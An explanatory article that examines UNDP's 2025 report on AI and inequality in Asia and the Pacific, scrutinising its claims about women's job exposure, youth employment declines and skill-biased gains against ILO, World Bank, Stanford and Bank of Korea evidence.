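# "The Next Great Divergence": UNDP on AI and inequality within Asia-Pacific countries

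## What does the report say about inequality inside countries, and why is it not the headline?

*The Next Great Divergence: Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries* is a report on artificial intelligence and development in Asia and the Pacific. The regional bureau of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), directed by UN Assistant Secretary-General Kanni Wignaraja, launched it in Bangkok on 2 December 2025. Philip Schellekens, the bureau's chief economist, presented the report, and LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) names Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics, as its principal author. The report bases its analysis on nine background papers by outside scholars. UNDP (2025) published these in a separate volume, with a disclaimer that the views are the scholars' and not necessarily UNDP's.

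Historians use "Great Divergence" for the split in living standards that began with the Industrial Revolution. According to UNDP's article *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), most countries were poor in 1800, life expectancy was below 40 and incomes hardly differed between regions, but by 1900 the industrialised powers had pulled far ahead. Schellekens expects AI to have a similar effect. He told reporters in Geneva that it is "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025).

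### The terms

Between-country inequality is the difference between the averages of whole countries. Within-country inequality is the difference in income, work, skills or access among people of the same country. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose everyone in a rich country earns 50, while in a poor country half the people earn 8 and the other half earn 12. The averages are 50 and 10, a ratio of five to one. If AI makes the better-paid half of the poor country far more productive, so that they earn 30 while the rest earn 10, the poor country's average doubles to 20 and the ratio between the countries falls to two and a half. But within the poor country, the better-paid half go from earning one and a half times as much as the rest to earning three times as much.

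Global inequality fell in the 2000s because national averages drew closer together, but inequality inside countries generally kept rising. UN Nepal notes that income inequality rose most sharply in the developing countries that grew fastest.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks of a job. A payroll clerk's job is highly exposed if AI could do most of it, but that doesn't determine what happens to the clerk. The firm may dismiss the clerk or never hire the next one, which is displacement, or the clerk may stay and get more done with AI's help, which is augmentation. Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean* reports that nearly one in four workers in Southeast Asia could see generative AI reshape their jobs. That figure measures exposure and is not a forecast of unemployment.

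UNDP's own staff make the mistake of treating exposure to automation as replacement. The launch press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (UNDP, 2025), describes women's jobs as nearly twice as "exposed" to automation as men's. A month later, Beate Trankmann, head of UNDP's China office, told an audience in Beijing that the clerical roles where women are concentrated are twice as likely to be "replaced" (Trankmann, 2026, *Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann at the Policy Dialogue on AI*).

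### From "within" to "between"

*The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens's (2025) slide presentation of the report, starts with a list of ways the conversation about AI and development should change. It puts "inequality within countries" in the "From" column, along with "hysteria and hype" and "cookie-cutter solutions", and "inequality between countries" in the "To" column.

Yet much of the evidence in the same presentation concerns groups of people inside countries. Its charts cover income and wealth gaps, phone ownership among women and men, computer skills in cities and the countryside, younger and older workers, and people who do gig work online. Two of the most relevant charts, on the exposure of women's jobs to AI and on how much inequality within countries lowers human development, are among the spare slides after the closing "Thank you".

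The case for focusing on inequality between countries predates the report. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a think-tank blog post written as part of a UNDP initiative and tied to the then forthcoming report, accepts that AI could widen gaps inside countries by rewarding the highly skilled and the owners of the technology. But it calls inequality between nations the "bigger, and far-less explored, concern", for three reasons. First, rich countries are better equipped to benefit from AI. Fixed broadband there costs 1 percent of monthly income per head, compared with 31 percent in low-income countries. Second, rich countries have the safety nets and training schemes to absorb job losses, although they may well face more of them because more of their jobs are skill-intensive. Third, AI may block the routes by which poorer countries have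 been catching up, first export manufacturing and then outsourced services such as call centres.

These are decent reasons to worry about inequality between countries, but they don't show that it is a bigger worry than inequality inside them. The post doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and it ends by saying that both are expected to increase global inequality. It may well be right that inequality between countries is "far-less explored", which would justify a report on it, but that doesn't show that the effect is larger. The history above supports a better argument. If only convergence between countries has been reducing global inequality, then a technology that stops convergence leaves nothing to offset the rise inside countries.

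Inequality between countries and inequality within them are also harder to separate than the slide implies. The blog post cites an estimate that automation could eliminate as many as 60 percent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment sector by 2030. Losses on that scale would hold back the country's average income, leaving it further behind richer countries. They would also increase inequality inside Bangladesh, because they would fall on garment workers and largely spare higher earners such as bankers.

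Shifting the focus to inequality between countries is useful mainly because it draws attention to remedies that only make sense at the country level. UNDP's January 2026 article proposes that governments pool computing power and data as regional public goods, for instance through a shared research cloud for Southeast Asia, which redistribution inside Laos could not produce. The shift also helps correct a debate in which rich countries talk largely about their own workers.

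The cost is that averages conceal people, and one of the background papers contains a good illustration. Shen Zhou and Xufeng Zhu sort countries into four categories by their capacity to deploy AI, to spread its benefits through the economy, to protect people from disruption and to steer their own long-term development. China as a whole could go in the top category, alongside Singapore and South Korea. Zhou and Zhu then take China apart. Beijing, Shanghai and other eastern cities stay at the top. Inland provinces such as Henan and Sichuan drop to the second category, because social support there has not kept up with AI in factories and farms. The northeastern and western regions land in the third or fourth. So a ranking of countries puts someone in the far west of China level with a Singaporean. (The sorting is rough, as Zhou and Zhu admit, and they set no numerical thresholds for it. The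 point survives that.)

UNDP has used the phrase more broadly before. Its 2019 Human Development Report warned of a "new great divergence" in society, in a passage reposted on the blog Desdemona Despair. Elsewhere in the UN, *AI's Dividing Line*, a summary by the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, has a separate part on inequalities within countries, covering the urban-rural divide, women, and young people.

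### The capability gap and the vulnerability gap

UNDP explains the coming divergence through two gaps. The capability gap is inequality in the means to benefit from AI, such as skills, connectivity and computing power. The vulnerability gap is inequality in the risk of harm from AI and in protection against it. Schellekens's table of the two gaps compares countries in every row. Frontier economies capture the productivity boom, while latecomers lack the digital systems to take part. High-income nations pay for retraining, while Viet Nam and the Philippines face worker displacement without the public money to cushion it. Governments with weak regulators come to depend on foreign AI systems they cannot audit.

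The January 2026 article still defines the capability and vulnerability gaps as asymmetries that amplify AI's unequal effects "across countries", but its figures for them are mostly about groups of people. It illustrates the capability gap with South Asian women's lower smartphone ownership, and the vulnerability gap with women's jobs exposed to AI and falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25. By April the definition had widened to include such groups. James George, the acting head of UNDP's China office, wrote in UNDP's *How to ensure women don't get left out* (2026) of capability and vulnerability gaps "between genders, generations and nations".

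This extension works well enough for capability. A woman without a phone cannot use an AI tutor, just as a country without reliable electricity cannot run a data centre. Vulnerability is harder to extend because it depends on both exposure to AI and lack of protection, which need not go together. Zhou and Zhu report that about half of all jobs in the region's advanced economies are exposed to AI, against about a quarter in its emerging and developing ones. On exposure alone, the rich countries would be more vulnerable. UNDP concludes that poor countries are more vulnerable because they have so little protection.

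Inside a country, the people least able to use AI may not be the people whose jobs are most exposed to it. A subsistence farmer with no phone is on the wrong side of the capability gap, but AI can take over little of the farmer's work, and one of Schellekens's slides describes manual jobs as "largely unaffected". A call-centre agent in Manila has an internet connection, English and computer skills, but is among the most exposed workers in the region. The January article concludes that disruption will fall "most heavily on populations least prepared to manage them". That is a reasonable reading of the evidence for countries, but applying it to individuals would require evidence about who has savings, insurance or another job to go to.

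### The starting point

AI is being introduced in countries that were already unequal. According to UN Nepal, the top tenth of earners received 41 percent of national income in China in 2016, compared with 37 percent in Europe and 47 percent in the United States. These figures are a decade old and cover only one country in the region, but they show that fast growth did not prevent wide income gaps.

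Schellekens also uses a broader measure, the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index. The ordinary index combines three averages, for life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. The adjusted version reduces the score for each according to how unevenly people share it. The reduction is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. If two people have 2 and 8, the ordinary mean is 5 and the geometric mean (the square root of 2 times 8) is 4, so the reduction is 20 percent. If both have 5, the means are equal and there is no reduction. The three reduced scores form a single index, and the percentage by which it falls short of the ordinary one is the loss from inequality. Schellekens's chart shows such a loss in every region of the world. The measure does not capture whether the people with the least schooling also have the lowest incomes and the shortest lives.

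Many workers in Asia and the Pacific also have informal jobs, meaning jobs without a formal contract, registration or social protection. Trankmann puts their number at 1.3 billion, in a region where 200 million people live in extreme poverty. According to UNDP's overview page for the report, *The Next Great Divergence*, an estimated 88 percent of jobs in India and close to 60 percent in Indonesia are informal.

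The 88 percent figure shows how few Indians have anything to fall back on, because severance pay, unemployment insurance and retraining by employers all run through formal jobs. It doesn't show how many Indians AI threatens, since much informal work is manual, on farms, building sites and street stalls, and AI can do little of it for now. Trankmann proposes adapting social protection for "workers in routine cognitive roles", many of whom presumably have office jobs and contracts. That may be the right place to start in dealing with displacement by AI, but it would not help most of the 1.3 billion informal workers, and a clerk who loses an office job and turns to informal work would join them.

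### Wignaraja's young woman

Wignaraja's statement in the press release is about gaps "between those shaping AI and those being shaped by it", by which UNDP meant gaps between countries. *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), a UNDP blog post published ten days before the launch, uses nearly the same words to distinguish countries that build the tools from countries "that absorb the impact". The phrase could also describe a gap between people in the same country, such as a software engineer in Bengaluru and a farm labourer in Bihar.

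UNDP used the Bangkok launch to draw attention to inequality between countries, but its regional director named a central question that concerns people inside them. She said the question for UNDP is how AI affects the most vulnerable person, who in most of the region's countries is a young woman. *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (UNDP, 2025) quotes the director as saying, "If you protect her, you protect the entire population."

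Wignaraja's colleagues continued this line of thought in 2026. *UNDP Nepal Resident Representative Kyoko Yokosuka's speech at the Nepal launch* (2026) proposed testing every public use of AI by whether it can reach women farmers in Karnali, a remote province. When the report is discussed in a single country, the focus shifts almost automatically from inequality between countries to inequality within that country.

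Protecting the young woman can protect everyone if the protection is universal and she is the last person it reaches. A benefits system that works for a woman with little schooling, a borrowed phone and a minority language will probably work for her better-off neighbours. In Shenzhen at the end of July, Schellekens made the related argument that designers must build inclusiveness into technology from the early stages (Xinhua's *Experts at UNDP event call for inclusive technologies to benefit all* (2026)).

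The argument fails where protection is targeted or where people face different dangers. George describes a UNDP bootcamp that has given more than 5,000 girls in rural China hands-on experience with AI and other technologies. The program is worthwhile, but it does nothing for a 50-year-old man whose factory closes. According to Fortune, the report's list of people at risk of exclusion includes older people and those displaced by war or climate disasters. They face different dangers from a young woman, so protecting her would not necessarily protect them.

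Trankmann reaches the same conclusion another way, arguing that the whole economy suffers when half the population lacks the skills or devices to use new technology. Such spillovers are plausible, but a larger economy does not in itself protect anybody.

The figures that UNDP cites do not show whether a young woman is the most vulnerable, though the choice is intuitive because George places women where the divides of gender, age, income and geography meet. The exposure figures compare women and men of all ages. The employment figures compare younger workers with older ones and, according to Schellekens's slide, rest on American data. Combining them assumes that the disadvantages add up in the same person, but a young woman with an office job exposed to AI and a young woman with no phone in Karnali may need protection from different things.

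## Are women's jobs in Asia and the Pacific more exposed to AI than men's?

In Southeast Asia, women's jobs are about twice as exposed to AI as men's, which matches UNDP's figure. In South Asia, men's jobs are more exposed, according to the most recent figures. UNDP's claim doesn't show this difference because it combines worldwide figures with a regional chart from an older study.

In the January 2026 article, Schellekens gives figures for the press release's claim that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. In "a recent sample", about 4.7 percent of employed women and 2.4 percent of employed men had highly exposed jobs. The article doesn't name the region the sample came from, but UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) gives the same two figures as worldwide averages, rather than averages for Asia and the Pacific. They come from an index that the International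 Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, published with a Polish research institute in May 2025.

According to a spare slide in Schellekens's presentation, women are more exposed than men to automation by AI "across Asia and the Pacific". Schellekens credits the slide's chart to the United Nations' *Mind the AI Divide* (2024), written jointly with the ILO. That report uses the ILO's 2023 scoring method, which the 2025 index has since refined, and finds that women's exposure is more than double men's in "most regions". The 4.7 and 2.4 percent figures come from the 2025 index, but they describe the whole world rather than the region.

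### How the ILO scores a job

For the index in *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) took nearly 30,000 tasks from Polish descriptions of occupations. According to a summary by Aix-Marseille University, they surveyed 1,640 workers about how far AI could automate such tasks, and a panel of international experts then discussed the results over several rounds. They used these judgments to develop an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks listed under the 436 entries in the international classification of occupations.

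The next step is to sort the occupations into four levels. An occupation's level depends on the average score of its tasks and on how much the scores vary. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a payroll clerk's five tasks score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.7 and the scores are close together, so AI could do most of the job, and the clerk goes in the highest-exposure category. A hotel manager's tasks might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.5 and vary widely. AI could write the manager's reports and staff rotas, but it couldn't inspect the kitchen, so the manager goes in a lower category. (These scores are invented.)

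Finally, the ILO applies the levels to labour force surveys, which record how many women and men work in each occupation in each country. It then divides the number of women in top-category occupations by the number of all employed women, which gives a figure such as 4.7 percent.

The index gives each occupation a single exposure score, so female and male payroll clerks count as equally exposed. The gender gap in the index therefore comes entirely from women and men having different occupations. Women and men with the same job title may often do different work, which the index doesn't capture.

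The index also gives a clerk in Dhaka the same score as a clerk in Warsaw, which is a bigger problem for Asia. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, used skills surveys to check what people actually do at work. They found that workers in developing countries perform far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the main targets of generative AI, even in occupations that the index classes as highly exposed. Human Resources Online reports that many developing countries move down the exposure ranking once the scores reflect this. The scores probably also understate exposure in some ways, because they date from early 2025 and AI can do considerably more now.

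### Why clerical work drives the gap

Clerical work is largely handling text and numbers according to rules, which generative AI does well. In the 2024 report, the United Nations rated 24 percent of clerical tasks as highly exposed to automation and another 58 percent as having medium exposure. In every other major group of occupations, only 1 to 4 percent of tasks were highly exposed. Clerical jobs still rank highest in the 2025 index, although the ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* notes that exposure has risen in some media, software and finance occupations.

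Women and men tend to work in different occupations, and women hold a disproportionate share of clerical jobs. The ILO's March 2026 brief, *Gen AI, Occupational Segregation and Gender Equality in the World of Work*, finds that 29 percent of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 percent of male-dominated ones. The relative gap is much wider in the highest exposure categories, at 16 percent against 3 percent. Secretaries, receptionists, payroll clerks and accounting assistants account for much of this gap.

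These percentages count occupations rather than workers, so a rare occupation weighs as much as a common one. According to People Matters' *Women face higher risks from Gen AI in the workplace, ILO report*, 28 percent of mixed occupations are exposed, almost the same share as for female-dominated ones. Male-dominated occupations are less exposed at that broad level because many of them are in construction, farming and manual trades, where AI can't do much of the work. Female-dominated occupations stand out only at the highest level of exposure, because of clerical work.

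Most highly exposed occupations dominated by men are in computing, such as software and web development. A future index will probably score programming as more exposed, which could narrow the gender gap even if women's jobs are no less exposed.

Many of the exposed jobs are good ones. The 2024 report describes call centres and similar outsourced services in India and the Philippines as an important source of formal, relatively well-paid work, particularly for women. It profiles exposed workers only in Latin America, where those most exposed to automation are educated urban women in the top fifth of the income distribution. If the pattern is similar in Asia, most of the women counted in UNDP's figure are not the poorest, and Wignaraja's most vulnerable young woman is probably not among them.

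### What "twice as exposed" means

Worldwide, 4.7% of employed women work in the category of jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 2.4% of employed men. Women are almost twice as likely as men to hold these jobs, but only a small minority of either sex does.

It also holds only for the top category of exposure. Counting all four levels, UN Women's *Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) puts 27.6 percent of women's employment and 21.1 percent of men's in exposed occupations, a ratio of 1.3. Schellekens's January wording is therefore accurate for the world as a whole, because it refers to "high exposure". The press release omits "high" and is inaccurate in describing women's jobs as "nearly twice as exposed". Another of Schellekens's slides misstates the mechanism by describing women as facing "2x higher exposure to automation in clerical roles". The index gives women and men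 in the same clerical role the same exposure, and women are more exposed overall because more of them have such roles.

Even when women's jobs are exposed at twice the rate of men's, more men than women can be affected if many more men are employed. In a hypothetical country with 100 million employed women and 300 million employed men, the worldwide rates of 4.7% for women and 2.4% for men would put 4.7 million women and 7.2 million men in the top category. Women make up a larger share of the actual global workforce than in this example, and UN Women counts 65 million women's jobs and 51 million men's jobs at high risk of automation.

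The gap also depends on whether the percentages are of workers or of all adults. If the invented country has 400 million adults of each sex, about 1.2 percent of all women and 1.8 percent of all men have a top-category job, and the gap reverses. Nearly 770 million women in the region are outside the labour force, according to UNDP's report as quoted by Euronews (2025), and an index of jobs does not count them.

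The ILO expects AI to transform most exposed jobs and eliminate few. A clerk who keeps their job could still face a heavier workload, closer monitoring or less say over how to do the work.

### Southeast Asia and South Asia

Southeast Asia's figures are close to the worldwide averages. ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), a brief on the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, puts 4.8 percent of employed women and 2.3 percent of employed men in the highest-exposure category. In Thailand and the Philippines, women are three to four times as likely as men to be in that category.

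In Central and Southern Asia, a grouping that includes India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, men's jobs are more than twice as likely as women's to be exposed to AI. In UN Women's regional breakdown of the ILO's 2025 index, 20.6 percent of men's jobs and 9.0 percent of women's are exposed across all four levels. The highly exposed share is 2.5 percent for men and 1.4 percent for women.

| Share of employment in the highest-exposure category | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's | Source |
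|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 | UN News |
| High-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% | 2.7 | ILO |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.1 | ILO |
| Central and Southern Asia | 1.4% | 2.5% | 0.6 | UN Women |

On the newer index, the slide's "across Asia and the Pacific" is wrong for South Asia, which includes the region's largest country, India. UNDP could have said more accurately, from the same data, that women are more exposed than men in East and Southeast Asia and less exposed in South Asia.

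The gap between women's and men's exposure grows with national income mainly because women's exposure is higher in richer economies. The share of women's jobs that are highly exposed is 1.4 percent in Central and Southern Asia and 9.3 percent in Europe and North America, while men's share is 2.5 percent and 3.5 percent. Richer economies have more offices, and women do much of the clerical work in them. These figures compare different countries at one moment, so they don't prove that India's will come to look like Europe's, but they do suggest what could happen if many Indian women moved from farms into offices.

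The 2026 segregation brief covers 84 countries and finds women more exposed than men in 88 percent of them, according to OHS Reps' *ILO report*. Women's average exposure is lowest in Africa and Asia, according to the brief as quoted by People Matters. But exposure is highest in the Philippines and small Pacific island states, where more than 40 percent of women's employment is exposed at some level, so an average for Asia is of little use to the Philippine labour ministry.

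### Why low exposure is not safety

South Asian women's low exposure largely reflects the work they do now. Feminism in India's *New UN Report Finds That Women's Jobs Face Greater Threats* cites a UN Food and Agriculture Organization finding that 70 percent of working women in South Asia are in farming and food production, compared with 36 percent worldwide. Many of the others work informally. The ILO's brief also links low exposure in poorer countries to women's low participation in the labour force and their limited access to formal work in health, education and public administration.

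A woman without a job exposed to AI can still lose the chance of getting one. If an insurance company in Lucknow automates its claims processing before it has hired many women to do it, no woman loses a job and women's measured exposure stays low, but women have fewer chances to leave farm work. An index based on existing jobs does not record this loss.

Unequal internet access may worsen AI's effects on women. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler find that developing economies are less exposed to automation than rich ones but have similar potential for augmentation, which in theory favours them. But eTrade for all reports from the same research that workers in automatable jobs are often already online, even in low-income settings. AI could therefore reach the few women who have clerical jobs quite quickly, while poor connections keep many others from benefiting. Where labour protections are weak,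 even small-scale automation could do serious damage, according to UN News.

Knowing that a job has low exposure to AI is still useful for deciding what help workers need. If a woman who transplants rice for a living is vulnerable, the causes are low pay, insecure work and bad harvests, and treating her as a likely victim of automation would direct help to the wrong problem.

The argument about lost opportunities also depends on employers using AI for office work, and there is little evidence of this so far in Southeast Asia. The ILO examined a week of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in February 2026 and found relatively little use for office and administrative tasks, despite their high exposure. That is weak evidence, since it covers one company's product, and a firm automating its invoices would probably use other software. The employment figures are more informative. Between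 2017 and 2022, jobs in the highest-exposure category grew faster than those in any other. They kept growing from 2022 to 2025, but more slowly, and the ILO found no large-scale job losses. The slowdown could mean that employers are creating fewer of the clerical jobs that women would have taken, but the data can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years.

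## Does AI take work from the young and reward the skilled?

A hiring slowdown hurts first-time job seekers before it hurts people who already have jobs. UNDP warned in its launch press release that youth employment is "already declining" in jobs highly exposed to AI, especially among people aged 22 to 25. Schellekens adds in one slide that "older, higher-skilled workers may benefit".

UNDP gives two figures for the fall. Schellekens's January article puts it at about 5 percent "in recent years", and James George's April article puts it at 6 percent since 2022. Neither article mentions that the evidence is American. The slide does, with a call for caution, but it also states that the "patterns hold more widely".

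### The American payroll data

The slide cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, and both of UNDP's figures presumably come from that study. The three Stanford economists used payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They sorted occupations into five levels of exposure to AI and, within each age group, compared employment in the top two levels with employment in the bottom three.

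*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarizes the latest results, which run to June 2026. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If employment in both groups started at 100, it is now 89 in the first and 110 in the second, which puts the first 19 percent below the second. This gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15 percent in July 2025. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

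The best comparison for UNDP's 5 or 6 percent is the 11 percent, because both measure a fall in employment rather than a gap between two groups. Based on the newest data, UNDP's figures are too low.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists find no widespread job losses. Firms have mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has changed little.

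The effect on employment seems to depend heavily on how people use AI. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people. Where workers mostly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. A new accountant knows the rules from a textbook, while an accountant with 20 years' experience may also know which clients' figures to distrust.

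The study therefore gives some evidence that older workers may benefit. It doesn't support the January article's statement that they "experience productivity gains", because payroll records show employment and pay, not how much workers produce.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. These checks matter because young programmers might have had a bad few years even without AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work had changed how companies recruit. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs were also back to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just the end of the pandemic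 hiring boom.

Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when the economists account for it. Some of what looks like an effect of AI may therefore be a weak market for graduates in general. But the adjustment could hide part of AI's effect if AI is the reason employers want fewer graduates. Some of the trends also started before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the economists set up the calculation.

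They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a second American study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, with similar results for junior workers, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to similar findings in Britain. Interest rates alone would not obviously hit the young hardest in the occupations where AI replaces tasks. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

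### South Korea

The closest Asian equivalent is a study from South Korea's central bank, Oh and Han's *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment* (2025), which used national pension records. The records cover about 16 million people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder*. Over three years, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, with 208,000 of that decline in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, most of them in the same exposed industries.

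The bank repeated the exercise in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports that the loss had grown to 285,000 jobs over four years, 94 percent of them in highly exposed industries. Young people made up 29.3 percent of new hires in 2024–2026, down from 36.9 percent before the pandemic. Graduates of four-year universities used to have about the same unemployment rate as less educated young people, but their rate is now 7.0 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for the less educated group.

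South Korea's population aged 19 to 34 also fell, from 12.9 million in 2000 to 10.4 million in 2024, which would reduce youth employment with or without AI. But a smaller young population should mean fewer young workers in most industries, and almost all of the decline in youth employment was in industries exposed to AI.

The Korean researchers compare industries, whereas the Americans compare occupations. The Korean study therefore counts a receptionist at a software company as highly exposed because of the employer's business, which makes the link to AI looser. In both studies, employment fell less where AI supports workers than where it replaces them. The results differ on dismissals and departures. In South Korea's exposed industries, 49,000 young people lost their jobs over the past four years, compared with 37,000 in 2016–2019, so a lack of hiring is not the only problem there.

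Samil Oh, who heads the bank's employment research team, thinks AI sped up changes already under way at Korean companies, which preferred experienced recruits and had cut back on training. OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* found no link between generative AI and job growth in South Korea, but its data stop in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence against the newer figures.

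Even a temporary fall in hiring could do lasting damage. The Korea Times (2026) reports a separate central bank estimate that each additional year a young Korean spends without a job reduces later real wages by 6.7 percent. People who graduated in 2024 could therefore earn less for years than people who graduated in 2019 with the same degree from the same university.

### South Asia

For South Asia, the best evidence comes from job advertisements. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* draws on a database of 28 million listings from 2020 to 2025. The Bank's economists counted each occupation's monthly listings and tested whether those for occupations more exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. They compared each occupation with its own past, because some always have more listings than others, and with other occupations in the same month,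 to account for booms and slumps in the whole economy.

Job listings for call-centre agents fell by 24 percent relative to those for machine operators. Listings for software developers, accountants and proofreaders also fell behind. Listings for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose jobs are also exposed to AI but depend more on human judgment, followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs.

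This method cannot rule out a slump that hit only outsourcing and software. But *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, shows that India's exports of computer services surged over the same period. Companies were selling more while advertising fewer jobs, and AI explains this better than a slump does. Ohnsorge finds that hiring slowed in entry-level jobs that AI could replace, and sees the greatest risk for younger workers with upper-middle skill levels.

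Job advertisements show whom firms want to hire rather than how many people have jobs, and they miss anyone who finds work through personal contacts. Still, together with the Korean figures, they provide reasonable support from two parts of Asia for UNDP's remark that the patterns "hold more widely". In Southeast Asia, however, the ILO found no large-scale job losses in the most exposed occupations.

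### What employers expect

UNDP also cites a survey of employers but gives two different results. According to the text of its overview page, 75 percent of surveyed firms are "expecting job losses alongside new roles", while an infographic on the same page puts the share facing job losses at one in four. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, also gives one in four in its account of the report.

UNDP doesn't name the survey on its page. The numbers match a survey that the World Economic Forum published in 2023, in which nearly 75 percent of companies expected to adopt AI, 50 percent expected it to create jobs and 25 percent expected it to eliminate jobs. If UNDP used that survey, the one-in-four figure is correct and the 75 percent is the share of companies that expected to adopt AI.

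Expectations of job losses also don't show that jobs have been lost. According to *S. Korea* (Cho, 2026), a news report from April, AI had taken over roughly a tenth of tasks at about seven in ten South Korean companies, but experts had not yet seen a sharp fall in jobs.

### Jobs that AI complements

UNDP also claims that AI rewards skill. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) supports this claim by distinguishing exposed jobs that AI complements from those it may replace. A judge and a proofreader both work mainly with text, so AI can do parts of both jobs. But AI is more likely to help the judge and replace the proofreader, because people want a human to be responsible for a verdict and few mind whether a human does the proofreading.

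About 40 percent of jobs in Singapore are highly complementary to AI, compared with 3 percent in Laos, according to Hennig's IMF blog post *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies*. Within countries, the workers most likely to benefit are managers, professionals and technicians, who already tend to be better paid. Most of those at risk of displacement work in services, sales and clerical support.

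The World Bank makes the same distinction for South Asia. There, 22 percent of jobs are exposed, but they account for 42 percent of all wages, so they pay on average about two and a half times as much as other jobs. About 70 percent of the exposed jobs are complementary, which leaves 7 percent of all jobs both exposed and easier to replace.

So AI could increase inequality in South Asia mainly by making well-paid people more productive. Jobs lost to AI could widen some income gaps and narrow others. A call-centre agent in Bengaluru earns far less than a company director but probably more than a farm labourer. If the agent's job disappears, the gap between the middle and the top widens, while the gap between the middle and the bottom may shrink even though the poorest are no better off.

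Like the ILO's index, this classification treats everyone in an occupation alike. AI may well complement a senior lawyer's work, but a trainee who spends the day summarising documents is doing the work AI does best. A skilled profession can therefore reward people already established in it while becoming harder for newcomers to enter. According to IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026), professional services are among the South Korean industries where young people have lost jobs.

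### Why AI can help novices and still cost them jobs

There is good evidence that AI helps the least experienced workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant helped agents solve 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices solved 34 percent more, while the most experienced agents improved little. The assistant passed some of the best agents' knowledge on to beginners.

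*AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가* ("Does adopting AI raise productivity?") by Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) finds from a household survey in South Korea that AI saves workers 3.8 percent of their working time, or about an hour and a half a week. Less skilled workers and heavy users save the most. But Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* reports that the researchers found no matching rise in production, so some of the benefit may be a lighter workload.

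These findings concern people who already have a job, while the payroll and advertising data concern who gets hired, so the findings don't necessarily contradict the idea that AI rewards the skilled. Suppose a support centre has 40 junior agents, each answering 10 queries an hour. If AI lets each answer 13, the centre needs only 31 to do the same work. Those 31 have caught up with their senior colleagues, so inequality among the centre's staff has fallen. The other nine jobs have gone, probably because the centre didn't replace people who left. This hurts applicants, who don't appear in a study of the centre's staff.

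How many agents the centre needs depends largely on whether it gets more work. If AI makes its service so much cheaper that queries rise by 30 percent, all 40 agents keep their jobs. In India, computer services exports have grown, but not enough so far to prevent the fall in listings.

### Gig workers, farmers and informal workers

The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) notes that most South Asians work as farmers or in small informal businesses. AI is unlikely to replace these workers soon or to raise their pay much. Inequality could grow even if none of them lose work, because professionals in the cities benefit from AI.

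Online gig workers, who do tasks such as design, translation and programming for clients over the internet, are much more exposed. *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (Natarajan, Barua and colleagues, 2025), a UNDP background paper, compared postings for tasks that AI does well with postings for tasks that it does less well, before and after generative AI became publicly available. Postings for tasks that AI does well fell relative to the others, but the result was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

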